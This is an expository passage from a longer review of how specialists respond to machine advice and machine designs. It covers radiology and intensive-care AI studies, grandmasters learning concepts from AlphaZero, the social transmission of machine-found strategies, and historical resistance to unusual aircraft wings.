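Telling specialists to trust a good program more wouldn't be enough. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the program's prediction properly with their own judgment, most cases should go either to the program or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper with a similar experiment, found that without AI, clinical history helped radiologists most in the cases where it was most informative. The pattern reversed when the AI's predictions appeared next to the history. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI did not interfere with the use of history on average, but the average can stay the same if the history becomes less useful in some cases and more useful in others.

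### Unsafe advice in intensive care

Specialists also need to reject bad advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* and *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) tested this in simulations with intensive-care doctors. The doctors examined mannequins representing patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while an experimenter played the nurse. They chose doses of fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, before seeing an AI's recommendation.

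The researchers had deliberately made some of the recommendations unsafe. One was a large increase in vasopressors for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The doctors rejected most of the unsafe recommendations and accepted most of the safe ones.

This is reassuring about glaring errors, but doctors might have accepted less obviously wrong advice more often. In a pilot, doctors agreed with the designers' ratings of which advice was safe or unsafe 93% of the time, so the unsafe advice mostly contradicted what a competent doctor already knew.

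These studies also can't show how doctors would treat advice that looks dangerous but is better than normal practice. A simulated patient doesn't recover or die, so other doctors have to decide which advice counts as safe. The chest X-ray experiment has a similar limitation. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored every answer against the average opinion of five experienced specialists. If the program had correctly identified something that all five missed, the researchers would have counted it as a mistake.

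### Explanations and checking

In experiments, explaining an AI's advice has mostly failed to help users notice when it is wrong, although doctors and regulators often ask for explanations for that purpose. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. They were more likely to accept the AI's answer when it came with an explanation, whether or not the answer was right.

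Explanations didn't help the intensive-care doctors much either. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* found that the doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but spent no more time on the explanations beside the unsafe ones. They seem to have recognised the bad advice by comparing it with what they knew.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a reason for such results. They argue that an explanation is useful only if it lets a person verify the answer. A chess program can justify a claimed checkmate by listing the moves, and a player can check each one. A coloured patch on an X-ray may show which area influenced the program, but the radiologist still has to decide whether that area is diseased. Such an explanation can be accurate about the program and still be little use for deciding whether to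 believe its answer. Fok and Weld think most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation, which limits how much better explanations can help.

They also distinguish two ways of grading a person's reliance on a machine. One is by outcome, which means checking whether the person accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. The other is by strategy, which means judging whether relying on the machine was sensible given what the person knew. Most experiments report outcomes, so sensibly rejecting an unreliable program's rare correct answer counts as a mistake.

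### Three radiology departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists using AI in their ordinary work. Starting in January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours over ten months in three departments of a large US teaching hospital and took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses.

Each of the three departments had its own AI tool, and published studies had reported good results for all of them. None of the tools explained its answers. The radiologists first formed their own opinion and then looked at the tool's result, which differed from their opinion in most cases. At first, these differences made all the radiologists less certain. Only the lung specialists regularly used the tool's results in their final diagnosis.

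| Department | What the tool showed | How the radiologists responded |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Circles around possible nodules (small growths) | Investigated each circle and often changed their diagnosis |
| Breast cancer | Shapes around suspicious areas | Looked briefly and usually dismissed them |
| Bone age | An age for the child's skeleton, already filled in on the report | Wondered how the tool had reached it, but didn't investigate in the same way |

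The lung specialists investigated the areas the tool circled by zooming in, scrolling through neighbouring slices of the scan, changing the contrast and looking at the patient's earlier scans. In one case the tool marked three areas that a doctor had not flagged. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his report. When another doctor found that the tool was down, she phoned a technician and put the case aside while she waited.

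In the breast department, the doctors saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Over the years, they had looked at many marks on tissue they considered normal. One said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

#### Why the departments differed

Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because the lung specialists were overworked too. They were willing to spend extra time because the tool sometimes found a nodule they had missed.

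The lung radiologists' checks were also more likely to be conclusive. A blood vessel and a nodule can look the same in one slice of a lung scan, but a radiologist can tell them apart by scrolling, because the vessel continues through the neighbouring slices and the nodule stops. Breast specialists struggled most to judge whether an abnormality was malignant, which depends on its edges, density and history, among other things. Colleagues often disagreed about this, so a second look at a marked area might not help a doctor decide. The bone-age tool gave a single number for the whole hand, and the radiologists couldn't tell which bones it had relied on.

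This fits Fok and Weld's argument quite well, even though none of the tools gave explanations. The lung specialists could use the tool's answers without learning how it worked, because they had a good way to check them. But the departments differed in many ways, and observation alone can't show which difference mattered most.

The study by Lebovitz and colleagues also can't show that the lung specialists made better use of their tool than the breast specialists did of theirs, because the researchers couldn't follow patients for long enough to find out who had been right. Ignoring the breast tool's marks may have been sensible if most were false alarms, but it could have harmed a patient if one of them was an early cancer.

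The breast specialists resemble the people in the first algorithm-aversion study, who lost confidence in a model after seeing its mistakes. But those people saw the true answer after every forecast, whereas the specialists usually saw only that the tool disagreed with them, not whether it was wrong.

### Rejection rates over several years

At another hospital system, radiologists became more willing to accept a program's findings as they used it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists had read for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking arteries in the lungs. In the program's first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then stabilised. When the program found no clot, they agreed about 97% of the time.

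These radiologists often saw the program's finding before forming their own opinion. When the program detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area. The radiologist could then check the finding fairly easily, without searching through hundreds of images. Because the alert came first, any tendency to favour a first idea would have made radiologists more likely to accept the program's finding. The developers also improved the alerts during the study, which may account for part of the change.

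Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say rejections may have fallen because radiologists learned that the program was usually right, or because of automation bias, meaning that they gradually deferred to it too much. Patient deaths stayed roughly the same, which is evidence against a disaster but doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The right acceptance rate depends on how accurate the program is. The researchers cite a review in which similar programs found 88% of clots and correctly cleared 86% of scans without one. If 15 patients in 100 had a clot, such a program would report about 25 clots, of which 13 would be real and 12 false alarms. Radiologists who accepted 88% of those reports, or 22, would accept at least nine false alarms. The hospitals' program may well be more accurate, in which case accepting 88% of its reports could be about right.

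Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the program reported, and others rejected almost none. Acceptance didn't simply rise or fall with how closely they examined the alerts. Radiologists who moved the cursor over about a quarter of the alerts accepted 91% of the reported clots, while those who did so for only 8% and those who did so for 45% both accepted 81%. Acceptance rates alone would not distinguish the last two groups, but the researchers suggest that the 8% group mostly bypassed the program and the 45% group vetted it carefully.

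Later scans offer limited evidence about who was right. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. When the first radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the program didn't flag, a radiologist and the program both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. The first radiologist may have been wrong, but treatment could also have dissolved a real clot by then.

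## Experiments on learning machine strategies and passing them on

To find out whether people have learned something from a machine, researchers have to take the machine away and give them new problems. A radiologist who accepts a program's finding, for example, may not get better at spotting clots without it. Two recent experiments tested learning this way, using strategies that people seldom find for themselves. In one, researchers taught four of the world's best chess players, and in the other, they taught more than a thousand members of the public.

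### Searching AlphaZero for new ideas

Chess players had already learned ideas such as the rook's pawn advance by studying AlphaZero's games. But people who study games this way mostly notice patterns they already have words for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead searched the program's neural network, without deciding beforehand what to look for.

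For each position, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights, *v*, on the numbers in one layer. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score, *v* · *z*, for how strongly the concept is present.

They found the weights by comparing plans. AlphaZero explores many continuations before it chooses a move. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and an inferior one from the same search, and looked for weights that scored the preferred one higher after each move *t*:

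*v* · *z*ₜ(preferred) > *v* · *z*ₜ(inferior).

For plans meant to prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many sets of weights can pass this test, so they chose the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero.

The researchers focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, enough to score about 61% against the other, so these positions probably involved things the program had learned late in training.

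Most of the resulting concepts were useless for teaching, because they applied to a single position or described something players already knew. Schut and colleagues removed these with two filters:

1. For teachability, they took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
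2. For novelty, they tried to reconstruct each concept's weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of what was left.

Fewer than 2% of the concepts passed both tests. A concept counted as novel if it was hard to reconstruct from AlphaZero's representations of a sample of human games. An idea that a grandmaster knows well but rarely gets a chance to play could therefore count as novel.

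The researchers searched two late layers where AlphaZero's games showed more variety than human ones, though the larger difference was only about 5%. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. This fits the idea that knowledge less like that of humans sits late in the network, but the deeper layers may also hold familiar concepts in a form that is harder to detect.

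### Teaching four grandmasters

All four players were current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, with no explanation in words and no hint about which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
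|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The journal article gives the fourth player's last result as 7 out of 15, or 47%. But it also gives a gain of six points, which matches the 44% in the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

In one puzzle, White had to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, let Black attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had picked. The detour permanently weakened the shelter around Black's king, because pawns can't move backwards, even though it looks like a waste of time. White could now give up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a bishop and a knight, usually counted as three each. The trade favours White here because Black's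 king is exposed, though it would normally be terrible. If the pawn had not moved, White would be losing after the trade.

Chess players know about provoking pawn moves and sacrificing queens. The grandmaster was surprised to see the two combined, and called the idea useful but "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept in the first session and two out of four in the last.

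Schut and colleagues report in the preprint that in some of the failures, grandmasters named AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which the researchers describe as overthinking. One player called a machine move practically "a wrong move". The players may have had good reason to reject such moves, because a move that works only if twenty precise moves follow can be worse for a person than a simpler one. Schut and colleagues observe that AlphaZero learned to play the best move, while people also take account of their opponent's limited strength, time and energy. Markus Zijlstra refused to play a naval Germany in Diplomacy because of a similar difference between what suits a program and what suits a player.

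#### How much the scores show

A puzzle counted as solved if the player's answer matched AlphaZero's. A grandmaster could therefore lose credit for an equally good move, or gain it by guessing what AlphaZero would do. Using a different program to measure how much each answer worsened the player's position would have made the test less dependent on AlphaZero.

The grandmasters also had no control group. The researchers compared the program they taught with a copy trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The players might have learned the particular concepts, or only that the natural move in these puzzles was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and reply that top players look for unexpected moves anyway. Their reply is reasonable, but the program trained on a concept also improved on unrelated positions, so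 the players could easily have learned something general too.

The study also used few puzzles. Across 13 concepts, players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept in the last session, improving on eight concepts, staying level on three and getting worse on two. Puzzle scores change by whole numbers, so with this pattern of rises and falls the ordinary standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.32, although the article reports 0.12. The gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than seven. It probably wasn't luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error suggests. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

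### Passing on a strategy that starts with losses

The grandmasters learned directly from the machine. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people could also teach each other a machine's strategy after the machine was no longer available.

Their 1,155 participants, recruited online, played a game on a network of 12 points joined by links. Each player made ten moves, and each move gained or lost points. Players could see only the links leading out of the point they were on. Near the start, they could collect 200 points a move by going round in circles. Links worth 400 were hidden behind three moves that each cost 50. In the best case for each strategy, the running totals were:

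| Moves made | Avoiding losses | Accepting early losses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600 | −150 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 1,050 |
| 7 | 1,400 | 1,450 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2,650 |

A reinforcement-learning program found the better strategy in about five minutes of training, over 20,000 practice rounds. It first settled on avoiding losses but later abandoned that strategy. People mostly kept avoiding losses. Random moves would have taken them to the 400-point links nearly five times as often. Practice didn't help, and participants with six practice rounds became more reluctant to take losses as they went on. One wrote, "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all."

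The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, all the players were human. In the other 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were trained programs, and everyone after that was human. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some of the five might be machines, but not which ones. They watched a replay of the chosen player's moves, repeated them, tried the same network themselves and compared results. Then they played new networks for the next generation to watch.

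In the human-only populations, one person out of 600 discovered the better strategy, and four others later learned it. In the mixed populations, people in the generation after the machines always learned it. Nine of the 15 populations kept it in every generation, and the other six had lost it by the end. By the last generation, every player in the mixed populations had learned through a chain that led back to a machine.

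Players who could learn directly from the machines scored on average about 405 points more than their counterparts in the human-only populations, but by the last generation the difference had shrunk to 229. Only about 40% of the later players in the mixed populations wrote a description of the strategy of accepting losses, though this was far more than the about 2% who did so in the human-only populations. Nobody passed these descriptions on, so the next generation had to work out the strategy from the moves alone.

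### Three conditions for lasting influence

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine can change how people solve problems if people are unlikely to discover its strategy themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better.

The first condition is about whether the machine makes a difference, since people would eventually adopt an easy strategy without it. The other two are about adoption, and a strategy can meet one without the other. For about ten years after Ken Thompson's calculation, chess players knew for certain that two bishops beat a knight, but they couldn't understand how. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists use its predictions but haven't learned from it how to make them themselves.

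The experiment shows that a strategy meeting all three conditions can spread, but not how common such strategies are, because the researchers adjusted the task over ten rounds of pilot studies until it met those conditions. In the first round, people failed to repeat the strategy even after seeing it. In the second, the researchers wrote it out for them, and only four out of ten could reproduce it. When a simpler version proved learnable, some people also discovered it unaided. In another round, avoiding losses happened to score better in a few networks, which confused the learners, so the researchers removed such networks. These difficulties suggest that the range of strategies too hard to discover but easy enough to learn may be fairly narrow.

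#### When the advantage comes late or hardly shows

In this game the better strategy is behind until the seventh move. Participants never had to judge it while it was behind, because they chose whom to copy by total score. If they had seen only the scores after six moves, the best loss-avoiders would have had 1,200 points and the machines at most 1,050. Copying the top scorer, as 87% of participants did, would then have spread the worse strategy. Specialists are often in this position, because they have to decide whether to continue with a machine's plan long before the benefit arrives.

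An advantage can also be too small to notice. If a new opening raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 51%, the player needs about 20,000 games with it, and 20,000 with the old one, before the improvement reaches two standard errors. At 100 games a year, that would take 400 years. Backgammon experts could see a difference this small because they had rollouts. Whether a strategy meets the third condition therefore depends partly on what tests specialists have. A program can instantly show Go players that a move is slightly better, but only by its own estimate, so they have to trust the program to some extent before they can see any advantage.

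The simulations in Brinkmann and colleagues' study support the same conclusion. When the researchers made the simulated scores noisier, or made learners less careful about copying the best performer, strategies that were hard to pass on failed to spread or soon disappeared. Careful copying mattered less if machines were present in every generation, as they have been in professional Go since 2017. But the simulation assumes that anyone who acquires the better strategy will use it, and the grandmasters who named AlphaZero's move but played something else did not.

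*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) reports a less encouraging result from an earlier experiment, which used a similar task in which people tend to avoid losses. Adding an algorithm to the chain of players improved human performance, but only temporarily. People also seemed to copy the algorithm's solutions less often than equally good human ones, perhaps because solutions that began with losses looked wrong. In the 2026 experiment, participants had to repeat the demonstrator's moves before trying the network themselves, and they lost points for departing from those moves. A specialist who dislikes a machine's proposal can usually dismiss it without having to practise it first.

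#### From online volunteers to specialists

Brinkmann's participants had very little to unlearn. They typically spent about 14 minutes on the study, earned a few pounds and had no reputation to lose by copying a stranger. Most specialists, by contrast, have spent years building the habits that a machine's strategy contradicts, and their colleagues may hold a failed experiment against them.

Grandmasters' habits are also better founded than those of participants in the network game. Avoiding losses was almost always the wrong approach in that game, because the researchers had removed the networks where it did better, whereas chess players are nearly always right to refuse to trade a queen for a bishop and a knight. A participant in the network game could learn one rule and apply it everywhere, but a grandmaster has to learn to recognise the rare position in which one pawn move justifies the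 trade. This is probably a large part of why the chess concepts were harder to teach, even to exceptionally able people.

### Teaching with more than examples

The grandmasters had only AlphaZero's moves to learn from. Go professionals describe a similar way of learning in Michelle Kim's report for MIT Technology Review. One top player says studying AI's moves is less about reasoning through each one than "developing a gut feeling", and another person says the best players still haven't worked out the general principles behind the moves. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, so they can find out why it rejected those moves.

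Language models may allow more direct teaching. Dharna and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which models explain their moves in English. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model should keep track of what a learner knows and misunderstands, and use this to decide what to explain next. That could help a grandmaster who has noticed the right move but doesn't trust it. It could also make a bad move more convincing, since explanations in earlier experiments made people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. A fair test would give one group of players AlphaZero's lines, another the same lines with explanations, and a third unrelated positions, then ask all of them to solve new puzzles.

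No such study with top players appears to have been published by late 2026. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) notes that researchers have paid much more attention to how programs learn strategies than to how well players understand them. The paper's method produces readable strategies, but so far they approximate a beginner's play, so a grandmaster would learn little from them.

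## Comparison with unfamiliar designs made by human engineers

Specialists who reject a machine's solution may distrust the machine or any solution that looks so unusual. Engineers have also rejected strange designs by other engineers, and these cases give some idea of how much resistance to expect when no machine is involved. Aircraft wings are good examples because engineers tested them thoroughly and recorded their doubts.

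### The Davis wing

An airfoil is the shape of a wing's cross-section from front to back. In the 1930s, most American designers picked one from a catalogue of shapes that the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, had tested in wind tunnels. *The Davis Wing and the Problem of Airfoil Design* (Vincenti, 1986) recounts what happened after a lone inventor named David Davis offered Consolidated Aircraft of San Diego an airfoil of his own in 1937.

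Davis found equations that produced a different airfoil for each choice of certain constants. Benitez (2026) writes in *The Davis Wing, the B-24 Liberator, and the Self-Made Bet* that Davis got the idea from the shape of falling water drops. Vincenti traces the idea to the Magnus effect, the sideways force on a spinning object moving through air, and concludes that the method was an exercise in geometry with no valid basis in fluid mechanics.

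Davis had no wind tunnel, so he borrowed a large Packard car, fixed a board on top and stood his model wings upright on it. He drove at high speed while a camera photographed the pressure gauges. After two years he decided that testing every promising airfoil this way would take the rest of his life. George Schairer, an engineer at Consolidated, later asked how he had chosen the constants in his formula. Davis replied that he had sat in a chair for three days and concluded "on theoretical grounds that plus one and minus one were best", but he didn't say what the grounds were. According to Benitez, he also guarded the formula in case someone stole it, so engineers had to judge a shape whose derivation they couldn't examine.

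#### Doubts about the tunnel

Consolidated had the California Institute of Technology compare a model of the Davis wing with one of the company's own designs. The Davis wing's results were so good that Clark Millikan, the professor in charge, and his staff first suspected an experimental error. They remeasured both models to make sure the outlines matched. They tested the Davis model twice more, some weeks apart, and got almost identical results. The company's model had a poorer surface, so they polished it to the same finish and tested it again, but it still showed nothing unusual.

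The oddest result was how quickly lift increased as the wing tilted upwards. Friction in the air should keep this rate below the value calculated for air without friction, but the Davis model almost reached it. Theodore von Kármán, the laboratory's director, pointed out that the usual calculation was only approximate and a more accurate one gave a higher limit, so the result was not impossible, as it had seemed. But the rate was still 6% higher than the laboratory's previous best, and Millikan couldn't explain it.

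Consolidated cared more about drag, which was about 10% lower for the Davis model at the lift needed for long-range cruising. If the wing causes half of an aircraft's drag, that reduction would add about 5% to its range. Millikan worried that the difference might come from the models' small size, because air flows differently around a small, slow model than around a full-size wing. Repeating the test in the same tunnel couldn't settle this.

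#### Adoption before explanation

Consolidated's president, Reuben Fleet, seems to have been less cautious. Three weeks after the tests he reported the results to an admiral. Nobody could explain the tunnel results when Consolidated chose the wing, but the company put it on a flying boat, which first flew in May 1939, and then on the B-24 bomber, which first flew that December. American factories built more than 18,000 B-24s.

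Engineers later attributed the Davis airfoil's performance to laminar flow. Air next to a wing at first moves in smooth layers, then becomes turbulent, which increases drag. The Davis airfoil carried its thickness unusually far back, which happened to keep the flow smooth for longer. NACA engineers were trying to do this deliberately. Abbott and Turner (1941), in *Lift and Drag Tests of Three Airfoil Models with Fowler Flaps*, compared the Davis airfoil with one of NACA's own in a low-turbulence wind tunnel. The Davis airfoil had favourable drag in cruise and climb, but NACA's had less drag up to a lift coefficient of about 0.7. (The lift coefficient measures lift after allowing for speed, air density and wing area.) A B-24 weighing 56,000 pounds and flying at 200 miles an hour at 10,000 feet needs a coefficient of about 0.7, so the better choice for a bomber wasn't obvious.

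This explains the model's performance much better than the bomber's. Benitez notes that slight roughness near the front edge greatly increased the airfoil's drag, and Dreese, in *Laminar Airfoils Made Easy*, argues that rivets, wartime metalwork and squashed insects left the B-24 with little usable laminar flow. According to Hush-Kit's *The Theory, the Myths, and the Few Fighters That Truly Achieved True(ish)* (2026), the flow over a P-63A fighter's wing became turbulent near the front edge in 1945 tests, but stayed laminar for 60% of the distance to the back after the wing was carefully sanded, primed and painted.

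The B-24's success is therefore weak evidence about its airfoil. The bomber generally flew faster and farther than the B-17, but it also had a longer, narrower wing. Its span was 110 feet, compared with about 104 for the B-17, and its wing area was 26% smaller. The drag that comes from producing lift falls with the square of the span, so at the same weight and speed the longer wing would reduce it by about 11% with any airfoil. A thick airfoil does make a long wing easier to build and leaves room for fuel, so Davis may deserve some indirect credit.

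Millikan's tunnel measured the models correctly, but he was right to doubt that the results would apply to a real aircraft. A bomber's airfoil has to work when it is dirty and slightly dented, and a comparison of two polished models couldn't test that. Designers stopped using the Davis airfoil soon after the war, when faster aircraft needed thinner wings.

### Whitcomb's supercritical wing

Richard Whitcomb of NASA's Langley Research Center could explain what his strange wing was meant to do. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing. On an aircraft flying a little below the speed of sound, some of that air becomes supersonic and then slows abruptly in a shock wave, which causes a lot of drag. Whitcomb flattened the top of the wing so the air would speed up less, and curved the rear edge downwards to recover the lost lift.

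Richard Whitcomb found the exact shape of the supercritical wing by trial and error. Tech Briefs' *Supercritical Wing Design Cuts Billions in Fuel Costs* recounts that his first clue was an airfoil for a vertical-take-off jet, in which gaps between the wing and its flaps seemed to delay the shock wave. He then added car-body putty to parts of his models, filed down others and kept retesting them. According to Space Daily's *How a NASA Engineer Created the Modern Airplane Wing*, he skipped the calculations, and the result looked almost upside down next to an ordinary wing.

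According to NASA's *F-8 Supercritical Wing*, few people accepted the design as practical. Unlike Davis, Whitcomb wasn't an outsider. In the 1950s, his idea of narrowing an aircraft's body where the wings join it had helped rescue the F-102 interceptor after disappointing flight tests, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Richard Whitcomb's Triple Play* describes. So neither his reputation nor his explanation overcame the doubts.

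Wind-tunnel tests suggested that the wing might let aircraft fly up to 10% faster, but the tests used small models, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Larry Loftin, also at Langley, wanted a flight demonstration because the wing was "so different from anything that we've ever done before". NASA fitted a Navy TF-8A Crusader with a new wing that cost $1.8 million. Gizmodo reports that the flights began in March 1971 and that readings from pressure sensors on the wing supported the tunnel results. Flights with two other types of aircraft also supported them.

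After the oil embargo of 1973, airlines wanted to save fuel more than to fly faster, and Whitcomb's wing design could do either. New airliners with wings based on it were entering service by the early 1980s, nearly twenty years after his first version in 1964.

The Davis wing went from its first tunnel test to a flying B-24 in a little over two years, even though its inventor couldn't explain it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Consolidated was designing a bomber as war approached, while airlines replace their fleets slowly. But it suggests that customers' needs can matter more than a good explanation from the designer.

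### Five attributes that speed adoption

The sociologist Everett Rogers gave a more general account in *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962. He identified five attributes that affect how quickly people adopt something new. Relative advantage is how much better it is than what they already use. Compatibility is how well it fits their habits, values and equipment. Complexity, which slows adoption, is how hard it is to understand and use. Trialability is how easily people can try it on a small scale, and observability is how easily others can see the results. All five depend on how potential adopters perceive them, so an advantage won't speed adoption if nobody believes in it.

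Here is how the attributes apply to two human designs and three machine-generated ones:

| Design | Relative advantage | Compatibility | Simplicity | Trialability | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis wing | About 10% less drag as a model | Suited ordinary aircraft, but wasn't in NACA's catalogue | Derivation obscure, shape easy to copy | Good: models, then a flying boat | Clear in the tunnel, hard to isolate in service |
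| Whitcomb's wing | Up to 10% more speed, or less fuel | Suited ordinary aircraft, but looked wrong | Principle easy to explain | Models cheap, flights expensive | Good after the flights |
| ST5 antenna | Much more efficient than the helix | Fitted the space and needed less circuitry | Shape hard to explain, easy to use | Very good: bent wire | Good: direct measurements |
| Move 37 | Little over the best alternatives | Broke a rule players learned early | Hard to see at first | Poor in 2016, good with later programs | Game result visible, the move's effect not |
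| Gravitational-wave detectors | Up to about four times as sensitive in simulation | Needs a new layout | A few designs explained, most not | Very poor | None outside the simulator |

The machine-generated designs don't form a separate group. The ST5 antenna has a better combination of attributes than either wing, and it reached orbit quickly. The detectors do worst on trialability and observability, and nobody has built one. A detector layout drawn by a person would be just as expensive to try, and physicists would probably hesitate over it too.

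A table like this is easy to fit to outcomes that are already known, and five cases are too few to test Rogers's theory. Research on larger samples gives it partial support. Louis Tornatzky and Katherine Klein reviewed 75 studies in 1982 and found that only three of the attributes were consistently related to adoption: relative advantage, compatibility and complexity. Most of the innovations in those studies weren't so strange that experts doubted they worked at all. When experts do doubt that a design works, a cheap trial may matter more, because they won't believe in the advantage until they have seen it.

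Some designers reduce the risk of trying an unfamiliar design by preparing a fallback. *The Design Revolution*, a NASA history, reprints a 1962 account of the P-51 fighter by Ed Rees of North American Aviation, the company that built it. Most engineers considered NACA's laminar-flow airfoil too revolutionary for a mass-produced aircraft. The company's aerodynamicists promised to produce a conventional wing within 30 days if the airfoil failed.

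### How expert reviewers score new ideas

Case histories can't show how much experts penalise novelty, because the cases differ in many other ways. Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl measured this penalty in an experiment, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). At Harvard Medical School, 142 researchers each scored 15 of 150 short research proposals about type 1 diabetes. The organisers assigned the proposals at random and concealed who wrote them.

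Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its medical keywords had never appeared together in earlier publications. A proposal with five keywords has ten pairs, so if four were new, its novelty would be 40%. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They were also harsher on proposals close to their own field, perhaps because they could see more of the problems.

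All the proposals came from people, so distrust of machines can't explain the penalty for novelty. The experiment provides a baseline for how experts treat novel ideas. It doesn't show that the penalty was a mistake, because new combinations may fail more often and the experiment didn't establish which proposals would have produced good research.

Researchers could test whether reviewers also penalize proposals for coming from a machine by labeling ordinary and novel proposals at random as the work of a person or a program. If reviewers marked down the novel proposals equally under both labels, their resistance would be to unfamiliarity. Experiments on algorithm aversion have varied the source of advice, but mostly with routine forecasts rather than unfamiliar designs.

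Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto made a similar comparison in a 2024 study of research ideas about language models. Expert reviewers who didn't know the source rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, though slightly less feasible. In a follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out an idea assigned to them at random, and other experts reviewed the results. Scores for the model's ideas then fell significantly more than scores for the human ones, and the model's ideas no longer rated higher. The first reviewers had therefore overrated the model's ideas by judging them before they were carried out. A current model might do better than the one from 2024.

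### What may be different about machines

Human engineers also try variations and keep what works. Vincenti makes this the basis of a general model of engineering knowledge in his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, and both Davis's drives and Whitcomb's putty fit it. A program can try far more variations, and this is the best-supported reason to treat its designs differently. Suppose a simulator scores many designs that are all equally good, with independent, normally distributed errors. The expected error in the highest score, in standard deviations, is:

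| Designs scored | Expected overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

An engineer should therefore discount the best score from a million candidates more than the best score from ten. Real searches don't meet these assumptions exactly, but the gravitational-wave program's useless peaks of sensitivity came from the same kind of selection. A person who ran an equally large search would have the same problem.

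There is also good evidence that programs violate unstated constraints. The tokamak controller used the wrong coils and the lens was more than 20 metres thick, choices an experienced engineer would rarely make. *NeuralFoil* (2025), which describes a program for analysing airfoils, lists requirements such as ease of manufacture and adequate performance outside the main operating conditions. It quotes the aerodynamicist Mark Drela, who said that designing airfoils by optimisation "is still an iterative cut-and-try undertaking", but adds that the results can equal an expert's, particularly when the constraints are unusual.

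Researchers have started to write down more of these requirements. The goal in *WingBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents design wings, is high lift relative to drag at a set amount of lift. A design counts only if the calculation gives valid results at three speeds, with the wing tilted between −10 and 25 degrees and a lift-to-drag ratio of no more than 40. A human designer might recognize an absurdly high ratio as a sign of error without being told. None of these conditions concerns strength or manufacture, so a wing could meet them all and still be impractical. Human designs can miss such requirements too, as the Davis airfoil did by needing a very smooth surface, so human and machine designs differ in this respect only by degree.

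The lack of a designer to question may matter less than it seems. Schairer could question Davis and learned almost nothing. Whitcomb could tell colleagues which features mattered, but they still wanted to see the wing fly. A designer probably helps more after adoption, when engineers want to adapt a design to a new purpose. Physicists spent months working out the reasons behind a detector layout, which a human designer might have explained in an afternoon. A language model can answer questions about a design, though its answer may not describe how the search arrived at it. The idea that specialists reject machine designs because there is nobody to ask is still conjecture, since no experiment seems to have varied whether a designer was available while keeping the design the same.

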